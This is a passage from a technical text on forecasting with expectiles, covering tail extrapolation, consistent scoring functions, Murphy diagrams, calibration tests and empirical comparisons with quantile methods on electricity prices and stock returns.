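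Schulze Waltrup and colleagues argue that estimates of extreme expectiles remain unbiased and approximately normal even when only a handful of observations lie beyond the matched quantile. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, expectiles did show less bias than sample quantiles at the 0.99- and 0.999-quantiles. But in their argument they treat the total weight in the fit as fixed, although most of it comes from those few observations. When one observation on average lies beyond the true expectile, 37% of samples have none there, and in all of these the sample expectile is too close to the centre. If the exceedances are roughly exponential, the sample expectile is too close to the centre in about 65% of all samples, so the errors are not symmetric.

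Sample quantiles have the same kind of problem. In a sample of 1,000, the lowest observation is the natural estimate of the 0.1% quantile, and it lies below the true quantile in 63% of samples. The second lowest lies below it in 26%.

Extreme-value theory offers a way to go further out than the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the approach for quantiles, where direct fits at extreme levels can have a large bias. The forecaster fits a quantile at an intermediate level α₀, estimates the tail index β from the observations beyond it, and extrapolates with the Weissman approximation:

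q_α ≈ q_{α₀} ((1−α₀)/(1−α))^(1/β)

The same step works for expectiles of heavy-tailed targets, because far out in the tail P(Y > e_τ) is close to (β−1)(1−τ). The expectile therefore grows at the same rate:

e_τ ≈ e_{τ₀} ((1−τ₀)/(1−τ))^(1/β)

For a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, the tail index β is 3 and the 0.99-expectile is 3.63. Extrapolating to level 0.999 multiplies this by the cube root of 10, or 2.15, which gives 7.8, compared with a true value of 8.1. The chance of exceeding the 0.999-expectile is about (β−1) × 0.001 = 0.2%, and the expected shortfall beyond it is about β/(β−1) = 1.5 times its value, or 12.

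The result depends on the accuracy of the tail index. With an estimate of 2.5 instead of 3, the extrapolated expectile is 9.1, and with an estimate of 4 it is 6.5. The formula also has to be applied to deviations from the mean, ideally standardised residuals. If it were applied directly to electricity use of around 500 MWh with the same errors, it would turn an expectile of 504 MWh into 1,085 MWh. The formula assumes a heavy tail, so it overstates the extremes for targets with normal or bounded tails. For those targets, the recovered distribution with well-spaced outer levels is the better choice.

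### Estimating the distribution first

One can also estimate the conditional distribution directly and derive the expectiles from it, as Schärer and Trutschnig (2026) do in *Estimating Conditional Distributions via Sklar's Theorem and Empirical Checkerboard Approximations*.

One method replaces each value of the predictor and target by its rank divided by the sample size. It then divides the unit square into N × N equal cells, records the share of the data in each, and spreads that share evenly within the cell. To forecast at a given x, it finds the column of cells that contains the rank of x. The shares in that column, multiplied by N, give the distribution of the target's rank. Looking up these ranks in the sorted outcomes turns this into a distribution of the target itself, and the expectile at any level is the value that satisfies the balance condition for that distribution.

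The expectiles at all levels come from one distribution, so their curves cannot cross, and the forecaster can get quantiles and probabilities directly from that distribution without converting the expectiles. Schärer and Trutschnig prove that the estimated expectiles converge to the true ones if the distribution of the target's rank changes continuously with the predictor's rank and the target is, for instance, bounded. The result also requires N to grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size.

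The simulations test the mean, the median and the variance, but not expectiles. With 10,000 observations, ordinary kernel regression estimated a smooth mean curve more accurately than the new method. The new method had the lower average error when the mean oscillated quickly, and the lower maximum error where data were scarce. On 1,466 insurance claims, the two methods had similar average errors. The new method's estimates are step functions of x, and it handles only one predictor.

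Estimating quantiles within columns does not solve the problem of the tails either. If the number of columns N is the sample size to the power 0.45, a sample of 10,000 gives 63 columns of about 160 observations each. The 1% quantile in a column depends on one or two observations, while a smooth expectile curve uses the whole sample.

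## Scoring expectile forecasts and testing their calibration

Forecasters can compare models with a score, which gives each forecast a penalty based on its outcome. The model with the lowest average penalty ranks first, but it may still make systematic errors. A calibration test looks for such errors by checking whether a set of forecasts agrees statistically with the outcomes.

### Why the score has to match the forecast

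Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and scored three forecasters. The statistician knew the process and forecast the true conditional mean each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
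| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist has a lower absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist has a lower relative error than both. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster who reports the median gets a mean absolute error of 0.86, lower than any of the three.

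A consistent score avoids this mismatch, because its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true value of the requested quantity. The score is strictly consistent if every other report has a higher expected score. The pinball loss is consistent for a quantile and the asymmetric squared loss for an expectile, but only at the level used in the loss. A forecaster who is asked for the 0.8-expectile but scored at level 0.9 has an incentive to report too high a value.

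### The full family of expectile scores

Gneiting proved that, under mild conditions, the scores consistent for the τ-expectile are exactly those of the form

S(e, y) = w (φ(y) − φ(e) − φ′(e)(y − e))

where w is τ if y is at or above e and 1−τ if it is below, and φ is any convex function. The bracket is the height of φ at the outcome above the tangent line drawn at the forecast. To see why every smooth φ works, differentiate the expected score with respect to e. The result is

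−φ″(e) (τ E(Y−e)₊ − (1−τ) E(e−Y)₊)

and the second factor is zero exactly when the balance condition holds.

With φ(t) = t², the bracket is (y−e)² and the score is the asymmetric squared loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 as the 0.9-expectile of tomorrow's electricity price. If the price is 50, the score is 0.9 × 10² = 90. If it is 30, the score is 0.1 × 10² = 10.

For positive quantities, φ(t) = −log t gives another useful member of the family:

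S(e, y) = w (y/e − log(y/e) − 1)

For the same two prices, the scores are 0.0242 and 0.0038. This score depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a 20% error gets the same score in a calm month as in a turbulent one. Under the asymmetric squared loss, a few turbulent weeks can decide the comparison. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, cite earlier work on volatility forecasts in which tests had the best overall power when they used scale-free scores like this one.

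People who care most about high outcomes sometimes multiply each squared error by the outcome. This changes which forecast scores best. For the numbers {1, 2, 3, 4, 10}, the forecast with the lowest weighted squared error is the sum of the squares divided by the sum, 130/20 = 6.5, not the mean of 4. A φ that curves more strongly at high values puts the emphasis there and keeps the score consistent. The Python package `scores` includes a function that does this for expectile forecasts.

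### Why consistent scores can disagree

Consistency guarantees only that the true expectile scores best on average. It does not determine how two imperfect forecasts rank. Suppose two forecasters predict the 0.8-expectile on two days, when the outcomes are 10 and 100. Forecaster A predicts 10 and 80, and forecaster B predicts 20 and 100.

| Average score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric squared loss | 160 | 10 |
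| Ratio score, φ(t) = −log t | 0.011 | 0.019 |

B does better under the first score because its error was 10 and A's was 20. A does better under the second because B's forecast on the first day was twice the outcome.

Such reversals cannot happen in expectation in two cases. In the first, both forecasters report the true expectile given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more. The better-informed forecaster then has the better expected score under every consistent scoring function. In the second, one forecast always lies between the true expectile and the other forecast, and the closer forecast has the better expected score under every such function. Real forecasts rarely meet either condition.

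### Elementary scores and Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues showed that a single family of simple scores underlies all the others. For a threshold θ, the elementary score is

- τ(y−θ) if the forecast is at or below θ and the outcome is above it,
- (1−τ)(θ−y) if the outcome is at or below θ and the forecast is above it,
- zero otherwise.

The penalty is therefore nonzero only when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of θ. Up to a constant factor, it equals the money the investor in the earlier tax example loses by using the forecast to decide whether to pay θ.

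Every consistent expectile score is a weighted sum of elementary scores over all thresholds θ, with weight φ″(θ). The asymmetric squared loss gives every threshold the same weight, 2. The ratio score weights threshold θ by 1/θ², so a threshold of 15 counts 36 times as much as one of 90. This is why the two scores rank A and B differently.

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. A's curve is zero except between 80 and 100, where it starts at 8 and falls to zero. B's curve is zero except between 10 and 20, where it rises from zero to 1. The area under each curve, 80 for A and 5 for B, is half the forecaster's average asymmetric squared loss. Neither curve lies below the other everywhere, so each forecaster has the lower average under some consistent scores.

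If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast wins or ties under every consistent score, because the weights φ″(θ) cannot be negative. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. Checking for it in real data takes only a finite number of comparisons. The difference between the two curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecasts and outcomes, so the forecaster needs to compare them only at every forecast and outcome, and just below every forecast, where the curves jump. B's curve, for example, reaches 1 just below 20 and drops to zero at 20.

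Ehm and colleagues compared mean forecasts of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers over 129 quarters. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, probably because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation before 1992. The 95% confidence bands for the difference in scores included zero at every threshold, so this pattern could be due to chance.

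Nolde and Ziegel remark that one forecast almost never dominated another in these data, which makes dominance hard to use for decisions. In at least one clear exception, covering 186 quarters, professional forecasters had a lower average score than a statistical model at every threshold when forecasting whether the US economy was in recession.

### Testing for a difference

The Diebold–Mariano test is the usual way to compare two forecasts under one chosen score, and its conclusion applies only to that score. It divides the average difference in score by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation, then compares the ratio with a normal distribution.

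Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions*, test all the scores at once. Their null hypothesis is that a benchmark forecast does at least as well as a competitor at every threshold. The procedure is:

1. At each θ, compute the benchmark's average elementary score minus the competitor's.
2. Take the largest difference over all θ and multiply it by the square root of the number of forecasts.
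3. Resample blocks of consecutive dates, recompute the differences, and subtract the original difference at each θ.
4. Take the largest value again, repeat many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the resampled ones.

In one simulation, the target depended on two independent predictors, and each forecast used only one of them, with twice the true intercept and slope. Both forecasts had the same mean squared error, so the Diebold–Mariano test with squared error rejected at about its nominal level. The new test rejected far more often, and its rejection rate rose as the number of forecasts grew from 100 to 1,000.

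The test also rejected when Yen and Yen swapped the benchmark and the competitor. A rejection therefore means the competitor is better at some thresholds, but the benchmark may still be better at others. For this reason, it is worth running the test in both directions and looking at the Murphy diagram. The resampling also assumes that the two forecasts are equally good at every threshold, which can reduce the test's power when the benchmark is much better at most of them. In *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017), Ehm and Krüger test whether one forecast is better given the information available at the time, not just on average.

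### Calibration of a single expectile

A score ranks forecasts but does not show what is wrong with them. For an expectile, the balance condition gives a simple check of calibration. The sum of the absolute errors for outcomes that fell below their forecasts, divided by the sum of all the absolute errors, should be close to τ.

Suppose that over 100 days, outcomes fall below a forecaster's 0.9-expectiles by a total of 850 units and exceed them by a total of 150. The shortfalls make up 850/1,000 = 0.85 of the total deviation, which is less than 0.9, so the forecasts are too low. Raising them increases the shortfalls and reduces the excesses, which moves this share towards 0.9.

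A forecast can pass this check and still be poor. Someone who forecasts the long-run 0.9-expectile every day will have a ratio near 0.9, although the forecast is too low in turbulent weeks and too high in calm ones. Nolde and Ziegel call the property tested by this check calibration on average. Conditional calibration, a stronger property, requires the balance condition to hold given everything known at the time of the forecast.

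To test it, they multiply the weighted error v_t = w_t(y_t − e_t) by quantities known the day before, and each product should average zero. The forecaster collects these quantities in a vector h_t, takes the average m of h_t v_t over n days, and computes

T = n m′ Ω⁻¹ m

where Ω is the average of (h_t v_t)(h_t v_t)′. If the forecasts are conditionally calibrated, T follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per element of h_t.

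Passing a calibration test does not show that one method is better than another. In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation, two methods that assumed the wrong error distribution when estimating volatility still had almost exactly the right share of losses beyond the 99% value at risk.

Gneiting and Resin connect scoring with calibration in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021). They refit the outcomes as an increasing function of the forecasts, which gives a recalibrated forecast, and also score a constant forecast. Suppose that the original, recalibrated and constant forecasts score 10, 8 and 15. Miscalibration then adds 10 − 8 = 2 to the score, and the information in the forecasts lowers it by 15 − 8 = 7 relative to the constant forecast. These two numbers help a forecaster decide whether to adjust an informative but miscalibrated model or find better predictors for a well-calibrated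 model with little information.

### A forecast designed to pass the test

Taylor (2021) showed that a forecaster can deceive a test that checks only whether the weighted errors average zero and are uncorrelated over time. Work with standardised outcomes z, which have mean zero, and toss a biased coin each day. With probability p, forecast a value A higher than any possible outcome. Otherwise, forecast a value B lower than any possible outcome, with

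B = −A p(1−τ) / ((1−p)τ)

If τ = 0.05, p = 0.05 and A = 10, then B = −10. On one day in twenty, the forecast is ten standard deviations above the mean, and on the other days it is ten below. Outcomes fall below the forecast only on the high days, which contribute 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to an average absolute error of 10. The ratio is 0.05, which equals τ. The coin tosses are independent, so the errors have no autocorrelation either.

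These forecasts are useless, and a consistent score detects this. With normal outcomes, their expected asymmetric squared loss is 9.6, compared with 0.16 for the true expectile. Taylor wants the calibration test to catch them too, because some evaluations use only calibration, and because a forecaster who issues them only some of the time might look competitive on both calibration and the score.

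His dynamic expectile test uses three quantities in h_t:

- the constant 1, which checks that the weighted errors average zero,
- yesterday's weighted error, which checks for autocorrelation,
- today's standardised expectile forecast, which checks that the error does not depend on the forecast.

The third catches the coin tosser. The weighted error is negative when the forecast is 10 and positive when it is −10, and the product of the forecast and the weighted error averages −9.5 instead of zero. The idea comes from Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test, which guards against the same trick for quantiles. Taylor acknowledges that other strategic forecasts might still pass.

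The third quantity causes a problem for two-step volatility models. If the standardised expectile is the same every day, the third quantity is a multiple of the constant, so Ω has no inverse and the forecaster should drop that quantity. If the standardised expectile varies only slightly because of refitting, the test can become numerically unstable.

### Intervals between two expectiles

Taylor scores the interval between the expectiles e_τ and e_{1−τ} by adding their asymmetric squared losses. Without the extra weight these losses put on outcomes outside the interval, both bounds would be best placed at the mean, so the score rewards narrow intervals but penalizes outcomes outside them.

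The calibration check for the interval follows from the balance condition. At the lower bound l, the condition gives a mean shortfall of τ(μ−l)/(1−2τ), and at the upper bound u it gives a mean excess of τ(u−μ)/(1−2τ). Adding the two and dividing by half the width of the interval gives

mean exceedance / half the width = 2τ/(1−2τ)

The mean exceedance counts outcomes inside the interval as zero. The ratio should be 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 for the interval between e_0.05 and e_0.95, and 0.020 for the interval between e_0.01 and e_0.99. A ratio above the target means the interval is too narrow for the exceedances that occur.

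The combined ratio can change little when the interval is in the wrong place, because smaller exceedances on one side offset larger ones on the other. If the outcomes are standard normal and the forecaster shifts both bounds up by 0.3, the combined ratio rises only from 0.111 to 0.128, while the ratio for the lower bound more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.105. The forecaster should therefore check each bound as well as the interval. Taylor's conditional test for intervals does this, using four quantities for each bound: the constant, yesterday's weighted errors at both bounds, and that bound's forecast.

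### Electricity prices on Nord Pool

Taylor applied these tools to hourly day-ahead prices from 2013 to 2018. He modelled each hour of the day separately, refitting on a moving window of 1,092 days. He reports 1,255 out-of-sample days, although six years of data minus that window leaves only about 1,100.

All four methods regressed the logarithm of the price on its values one, two and seven days earlier, the lowest log price of the previous day, and indicators for Mondays, Saturdays and Sundays. They differed in how they treated the errors:

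- AR-N assumed normal errors with constant variance.
- AR-Emp used the observed distribution of the residuals, also with constant variance.
- AR-GJR-GARCH-SkewT used a skewed t distribution and a volatility model in which positive and negative shocks have different effects.
- AR-GJR-GARCH-Emp used the same kind of volatility model with the observed distribution of the standardised residuals.

For each forecast, he took 10,000 log prices from the predicted distribution or a sample built from the residuals, converted them to prices, and computed the expectiles by reweighting. This avoids the error of exponentiating a log-scale expectile.

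The two methods with changing volatility scored clearly better on both expectile intervals and on the quantile intervals. Of the two, the skewed t version scored slightly better on the expectile intervals, while the version with observed residuals had calibration ratios closer to the targets. Their scores on the quantile intervals were almost the same. The choice of error distribution affected the expectile scores more than the quantile scores, which is consistent with expectiles being sensitive to the size of extreme prices.

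The conditional calibration tests often rejected calibration for the quantile intervals and gave larger p-values for the expectile intervals. This is weak evidence that the expectile forecasts were better, because price spikes make the weighted errors very noisy and the expectile test may have had less power. Taylor also gives no significance tests for the differences in score, and prices in neighbouring hours move together, so the results for the 24 hours are not independent evidence.

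### When the true model does poorly

Taylor's simulation shows how noisy these measures are. He generated 5,500 observations from a model with changing volatility and skewed t errors with a tail parameter of 4, and evaluated forecasts for the last 5,000. He compared the same kinds of method, using a simpler volatility model, and added forecasts from the true model. The skill score is the percentage reduction in the average score relative to AR-N.

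| Method | Skill, e_0.01 to e_0.99 | Skill, e_0.05 to e_0.95 | Ratio (target 0.020) | Ratio (target 0.111) | p-value, wide interval | p-value, narrow interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-N | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.122 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AR-Emp | 8.3 | 1.3 | 0.023 | 0.117 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AR-GARCH-SkewT | 19.5 | 9.1 | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| AR-GARCH-Emp | 19.7 | 8.7 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
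| True model | 19.5 | 9.3 | 0.023 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

For the narrow interval, the true model has the worst calibration ratio of the five models, 0.125 against a target of 0.111. For the wide interval, the true model barely passes the conditional test at the 5% level, and a fitted model has a slightly better score. The fitted skewed t model fails that test with a p-value of 0.00, although its ratio is exactly on target and its score equals the true model's.

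Some of this is sampling error. Even with normal errors and constant volatility, the narrow interval's ratio would have a standard error of about 0.004 in 5,000 observations, and fat tails increase it. The p-values for the wide interval are also doubtful, because the errors' infinite fourth moment makes Ω unreliable.

Sampling error may not explain everything. The true model's 95% quantile interval contained 94.1% of the outcomes, a gap that should occur by chance in fewer than one sample in a hundred. Either the simulated series was unusual or the true model's forecasts contained a small error. One series is not enough to tell which, or to estimate how often the test wrongly rejects correct forecasts. Estimating that rate would require repeating the whole simulation many times. Until someone does that, a rejection at an extreme expectile level is a reason to examine the errors but not enough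 to justify discarding the model.

The scores were more reliable than the calibration ratios. They separated the models with changing volatility from the others by a wide margin, whereas AR-Emp's calibration ratios looked good even though it ignored the changes in volatility.

### Scoring the whole distribution

After recovering a distribution from its expectiles, the forecaster can score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, it is

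CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

where the indicator is 1 if y is at or below t and 0 otherwise. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) gives the equivalent form, which is twice the pinball loss of the forecast quantiles averaged over all levels α between 0 and 1.

If the forecast is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is 0.5, the first formula gives two areas of 1/24, so the CRPS is 1/12. In the second formula, the quantile at level α is α itself, and the pinball loss averages 1/24 over all levels. Doubling that gives 1/12 again. An outcome of 1 would score 1/3. The CRPS has the same units as the target, and when the forecast is a single number it equals the absolute error. Among distributions with a finite mean, only the true distribution minimizes the expected CRPS.

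One could also average the asymmetric squared losses of the forecast expectiles over all levels τ. The true distribution minimises every term, and no other distribution has the same expectiles, so this average also rewards honest forecasts, provided the variance is finite. But it rewards different kinds of accuracy. A small error δ in one expectile raises its expected loss by about δ² times the average weight in that loss. This weight is small in the tails, where an evenly spaced grid of levels also has few expectiles.

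An error of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean of a normal forecast therefore raises the evenly averaged expectile loss about four times as much as a 10% error in its standard deviation. For the CRPS, the ratio is two. An equal average over expectile levels mostly rewards a good mean forecast, so a forecaster who cares about the tails should give the outer levels more weight. The expectile loss is also in squared units, so if the spread of the target triples, the expected expectile loss of a perfect forecast becomes nine times as large, while its expected CRPS only triples. Volatile periods therefore dominate the average expectile loss.

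*Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2022) develops alternative scores for whole distributions, for use when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other.

Expected shortfall needs separate treatment, because no score is consistent for it alone. Nolde and Ziegel score it together with the quantile. If q is the forecast α-quantile of a loss and s > 0 is the forecast expected shortfall beyond it, one suitable score is

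(y−q)₊/s + (1−α)(q/s − 1 + log s)

### What a fair comparison with quantile forecasts requires

Comparing a 0.9-expectile forecast directly with a 0.9-quantile forecast is meaningless because the choice of loss determines which one scores better. For a standard normal target, a perfect forecast of the 0.9-expectile has a pinball loss about 10% higher than a perfect forecast of the 0.9-quantile, but the perfect quantile forecast has an asymmetric squared loss about 16% higher than the perfect expectile forecast.

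A fair comparison converts both sets of forecasts to the same quantity and then scores them both ways:

1. Recover a distribution from the expectile curves, and another from the quantile curves, at each forecast date.
2. Read the same quantiles from both distributions and score them with the pinball loss.
3. Read the same expectiles from both and score them with the asymmetric squared loss.
4. If the whole distribution matters, compare the CRPS as well.

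Matching levels through h(α) is a shortcut that works only if h is correct. A forecaster who estimates h from data must use only the training period.

Converting quantiles to expectiles also requires an assumption about the tails, such as how the last 1% of probability is distributed if the quantiles stop at 0.99. For the exponential delays with a mean of ten minutes, moving all the probability beyond the 0.99-quantile onto that quantile lowers the mean exceedance at the 0.95-expectile from 0.83 to 0.73 minutes. A poor tail rule can therefore make good quantile curves look bad, just as a poor endpoint can spoil the quantiles recovered from expectiles. Reporting results under two tail rules shows whether the ranking depends on the rule.

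The two methods being compared should have the same predictors, the same training dates and the same amount of tuning. The test should use the difference between their scores on each date, because both methods face the same outcomes, so much of the noise cancels. If one or two extreme days decide the result under the asymmetric squared loss, the comparison should also include the ratio score or a Murphy diagram.

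## How expectile-based forecasts compare with quantile-based ones

In simulations, expectile regression is more precise when errors are close to normal, and quantile regression is more precise when tails are heavy. Few studies have tested both methods on the same real data by forecasting a later period and scoring both forecasts the same way. The study that comes closest uses electricity prices. There are more studies in finance, but most compare models that differ in several ways at once.

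### German electricity prices

Janczura (2024), in *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices*, compared two methods that differ mainly in the loss. Both start from five point forecasts of tomorrow's price and regress the actual price on them, so that each forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄ + w₅P₅

Quantile regression averaging, which Nowotarski and Weron proposed in 2014, finds a set of weights for each quantile level by minimizing the pinball loss. Janczura's expectile regression averaging does the same for each expectile level with the asymmetric squared loss.

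The data are hourly day-ahead prices in Germany from 2017 to 2020, with each hour of the day modelled separately. The five point-forecast models are all linear regressions on past prices, the type of day, and published forecasts of generation, wind power, solar power and demand. They differ in which past prices they use and in how they treat spikes. For each day of 2019 and 2020, the procedure was:

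1. Take the two years before that day, and estimate the five models on the first.
2. Use them to forecast the second year, and fit the weights to those forecasts.
3. Forecast the next day's distribution, then move both windows forward by a day.

The expectile version estimated expectiles at 59 levels from 0.001 to 0.999 and converted them to quantiles with the method of Schulze Waltrup and colleagues. The score was the pinball loss, averaged over all percentiles and hours.

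Janczura ran everything twice, once on raw prices and once after a variance-stabilising transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine (asinh) of the standardised price. The asinh behaves like a logarithm for large values but also works for negative prices, which occur in Germany. A price one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.88, and a price ten standard deviations above it becomes 3.0. Janczura then drew simulated prices from the forecast distribution and transformed each one back to the original scale.

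The table of results includes a simpler benchmark, historical simulation, which adds the distribution of a single model's past errors to that model's point forecast. Janczura described those errors once by their quantiles and once by their expectiles.

| Method | Prices | Pinball score | Share below 5% forecast | Share below 95% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, quantile | Transformed | 2.00 | 7.54% | 91.78% |
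| Averaging, expectile | Transformed | 1.98 | 5.26% | 94.28% |
| Historical simulation (Model 1), quantile | Transformed | 2.12 | 6.64% | 92.40% |
| Historical simulation (Model 1), expectile | Transformed | 2.12 | 5.16% | 94.12% |
| Averaging, quantile | Raw | 2.16 | 8.83% | 93.61% |
| Averaging, expectile | Raw | 2.18 | 8.02% | 94.16% |
| Historical simulation (Model 1), quantile | Raw | 2.36 | 7.28% | 93.72% |
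| Historical simulation (Model 1), expectile | Raw | 2.36 | 7.27% | 93.67% |

On transformed prices, expectile averaging had the lowest score of all twelve methods. It was significantly better than quantile averaging in 8 of the 24 hours and at 67 of the percentiles (one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, 5% level), and it was not significantly worse than any other method in any hour. The results at the 67 percentiles are far from independent, because neighbouring percentiles depend on nearly the same data.

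The difference in coverage is larger. Quantile averaging gave intervals that were too narrow, and its share of prices below the 5% forecast differed significantly from 5% in 21 of the 24 hours. For expectile averaging, the number was zero. At the 95% forecast, the counts were 22 and 3. (The caption of Janczura's table describes these as the hours without a significant difference, but the text and the coverage figures show that it is the other way round.)

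### Where the gain comes from

Historical simulation suggests that much of the gain in coverage does not come from expectile regression. Its quantile and expectile versions use the same past errors from the same model, and expectiles at enough levels determine the distribution of those errors, so the two versions should give almost the same quantiles. On raw prices they do, with 7.28% and 7.27% of prices falling below the 5% quantile forecast. On transformed prices these shares differ by 1.5 percentage points, so something in the conversion from expectiles to quantiles or in the back-transformation must have moved the quantiles.

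At least two things could have contributed to the 1.5-point difference. If the simulation for the quantile version drew only values between the 1st and 99th percentiles, its 5% forecast would really be the 5.9% quantile, which would explain 0.9 points. If the penalty in the recovery step had a strength fixed in absolute terms, it would smooth the distribution far more on the transformed scale, where the numbers are much smaller, and so widen the expectile intervals. Janczura does not give enough detail about either step to tell whether this happened.

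The benchmark also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from the regression itself. Across the five models, the expectile version of historical simulation lowered the share of outcomes below the 5% forecast by 1.4 percentage points on average. Expectile averaging lowered it by 2.3 points, which leaves 0.9 points for the regression. On raw prices, where the two versions of historical simulation agree, expectile averaging lowered the share by 0.8 points. Since the two estimates are close, about 60% of the improvement at the lower end probably comes from conversion or back-transformation.

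The gain in the pinball score is harder to attribute this way, because historical simulation scored about the same in both versions. More precise weights may explain part of the gain, and a short calculation shows how large that part could be. An error δ in a quantile forecast raises its expected pinball loss by about ½fδ², where f is the density of the target at the quantile. Quantile regression with p weights and n independent days has an average squared error of pα(1−α)/(nf²). For normal errors of constant spread, combining these two formulas and averaging over all levels shows that estimation error raises the pinball score by the fraction p/n.

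With 5 weights and 365 days, this is 1.4%. Expectile regression removes about a third of the squared error at best, which would improve the score by roughly 0.5%. The reported improvement is 1%, but it could be from 0.5% to 1.5% because the scores are rounded to two decimals. More precise weights could therefore explain a good part of the gain if the transformed prices have nearly normal errors, and less otherwise.

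The transformation mattered much more than the choice of loss. It lowered the score of quantile averaging by 7% and that of expectile averaging by 9%. Without it, price spikes strongly influence the squared errors, and quantile averaging scored better (2.16 against 2.18), although its coverage was worse at both ends. Janczura also recommends transforming the prices or treating outliers before fitting expectiles.

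One study of one market over two years can't settle the question. Historical simulation from the best single model scored 2.01 on transformed prices, almost as well as either form of averaging. Janczura also scored the forecasts only as quantiles. Scoring expectiles computed from both distributions would show whether expectile averaging also forecasts the size of extreme prices better. A forecaster repeating the study could settle the coverage question without simulation by applying the inverse transformation directly to each quantile.

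### Wind power and electricity demand

Other energy studies give less evidence about which method to choose. Taylor's Nord Pool study computed both kinds of interval from the same predicted distributions, so it compares volatility models rather than expectile and quantile regression. Janczura also cites an expectile factor model for day-ahead wind power (Melzer, Härdle and Cabrera, 2019), which describes many related curves by a few common shapes.

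Wind power is hard to forecast with expectiles because output cannot fall below zero or exceed the installed capacity. If tomorrow's output were uniform between those limits, Janczura's grid of levels would not reach the 1% quantile. Demand forecast errors usually have lighter tails than price forecast errors, so in theory demand should suit expectiles better than prices do, but this still needs a matched test.

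### Stock-market risk

In finance the usual target is a low quantile of tomorrow's return (value at risk) together with the expected shortfall beyond it. The main rivals are Taylor's autoregressive expectile models and Engle and Manganelli's autoregressive quantile models. The two families use the same equations, and their forecasts of expected shortfall can also have the same form. If the mean return is zero, Taylor's formula makes expected shortfall a fixed multiple of the expectile:

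ES_t = (1 + τ / ((1−2τ)α)) e_t

For τ = 0.00477 and α = 0.025, the expectile approach sets expected shortfall to 1.19 times the quantile. A common extension of the quantile models also uses a constant multiple, but estimates it from the data. The two approaches then differ only in the loss that determines the coefficients and in how they find the multiple.

The early papers do not show whether expectile-based or quantile-based forecasts are better. Taylor described the results of his 2008 models as competitive with established methods. Kuan and colleagues fitted no quantile model, so their study shows only how well expectile forecasts matched their own target. In the calmer 500 days after the estimation period, outcomes below the forecast made up 0.7% of the total distance between outcomes and forecasts for the S&P 500 and 1.1% for the NASDAQ, against a target of 5%. For 2003, with models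 estimated on the previous seven years, the shares were 3.0% and 2.4%. A quantile model with the same short memory would probably have missed its target in the same way.

*Semi-parametric Realized Nonlinear Conditional Autoregressive Expectile and Expected Shortfall* (2019) compares expectile and quantile models more directly, on seven financial return series. Its new model, which forecasts an expectile and expected shortfall jointly, did better than the older expectile models and the corresponding quantile model. Versions that also used intraday measures of volatility did best. Their forecasts were less extreme than those of the other models, which would let a bank hold less capital, and were not significantly inaccurate. The result favours expectiles, but it comes from the people who designed the winning model, and they compared particular models more than the expectile and quantile losses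 themselves.

In a longer test, Sasaki and Omori forecast IBM's return one day ahead on 3,513 days, refitting on a moving window of 1,500 days. They scored value at risk and expected shortfall together at quantile levels of 5%, 2.5%, 1% and 0.5%, using a consistent loss function that Patton and colleagues proposed in 2019. One of their three expectile models had the lowest loss at every level.

None of their ten rivals was an autoregressive quantile model. The nearest was a score-driven model, which forecasts value at risk and expected shortfall directly from daily returns and updates both after each day according to the slope of the joint score. The expectile models had better information, because they also used the realised quantile from three-minute returns. The fit to the full IBM sample shows how much this matters. At the 2.5% level, the losses were:

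- score-driven model, daily returns only: 1.422
- expectile model with realised volatility: 1.400
- the same expectile model with the realised quantile added: 1.324
- best of the new expectile models: 1.319

Most of the improvement came with the realised quantile. These figures are in-sample, so they show where the models differ but not how well they forecast. A fair comparison would need a quantile model that uses the same intraday data.

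Sasaki and Omori's simulations suggest that the tails of the assumed distribution are another cause. They generated 50 data sets with heavy-tailed, left-skewed returns and made 1,000 forecasts for each. The table gives the average joint loss for four of the models.

| Model | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best new expectile model | 1.363 | 1.556 | 1.792 | 1.962 |
| GARCH, Student t errors | 1.380 | 1.581 | 1.815 | 1.976 |
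| Score-driven model | 1.387 | 1.614 | 1.944 | 2.257 |
| GARCH, normal errors | 1.387 | 1.623 | 1.973 | 2.317 |

The expectile model's lead over the normal GARCH model grows from 0.02 to 0.36 as the level becomes more extreme, but its lead over the Student t version stays near 0.02. A reasonable assumption about the tails therefore closes most of the gap. Both GARCH models also leave out the extra volatility that follows losses in the simulated data, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

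### Combining the two kinds of forecast

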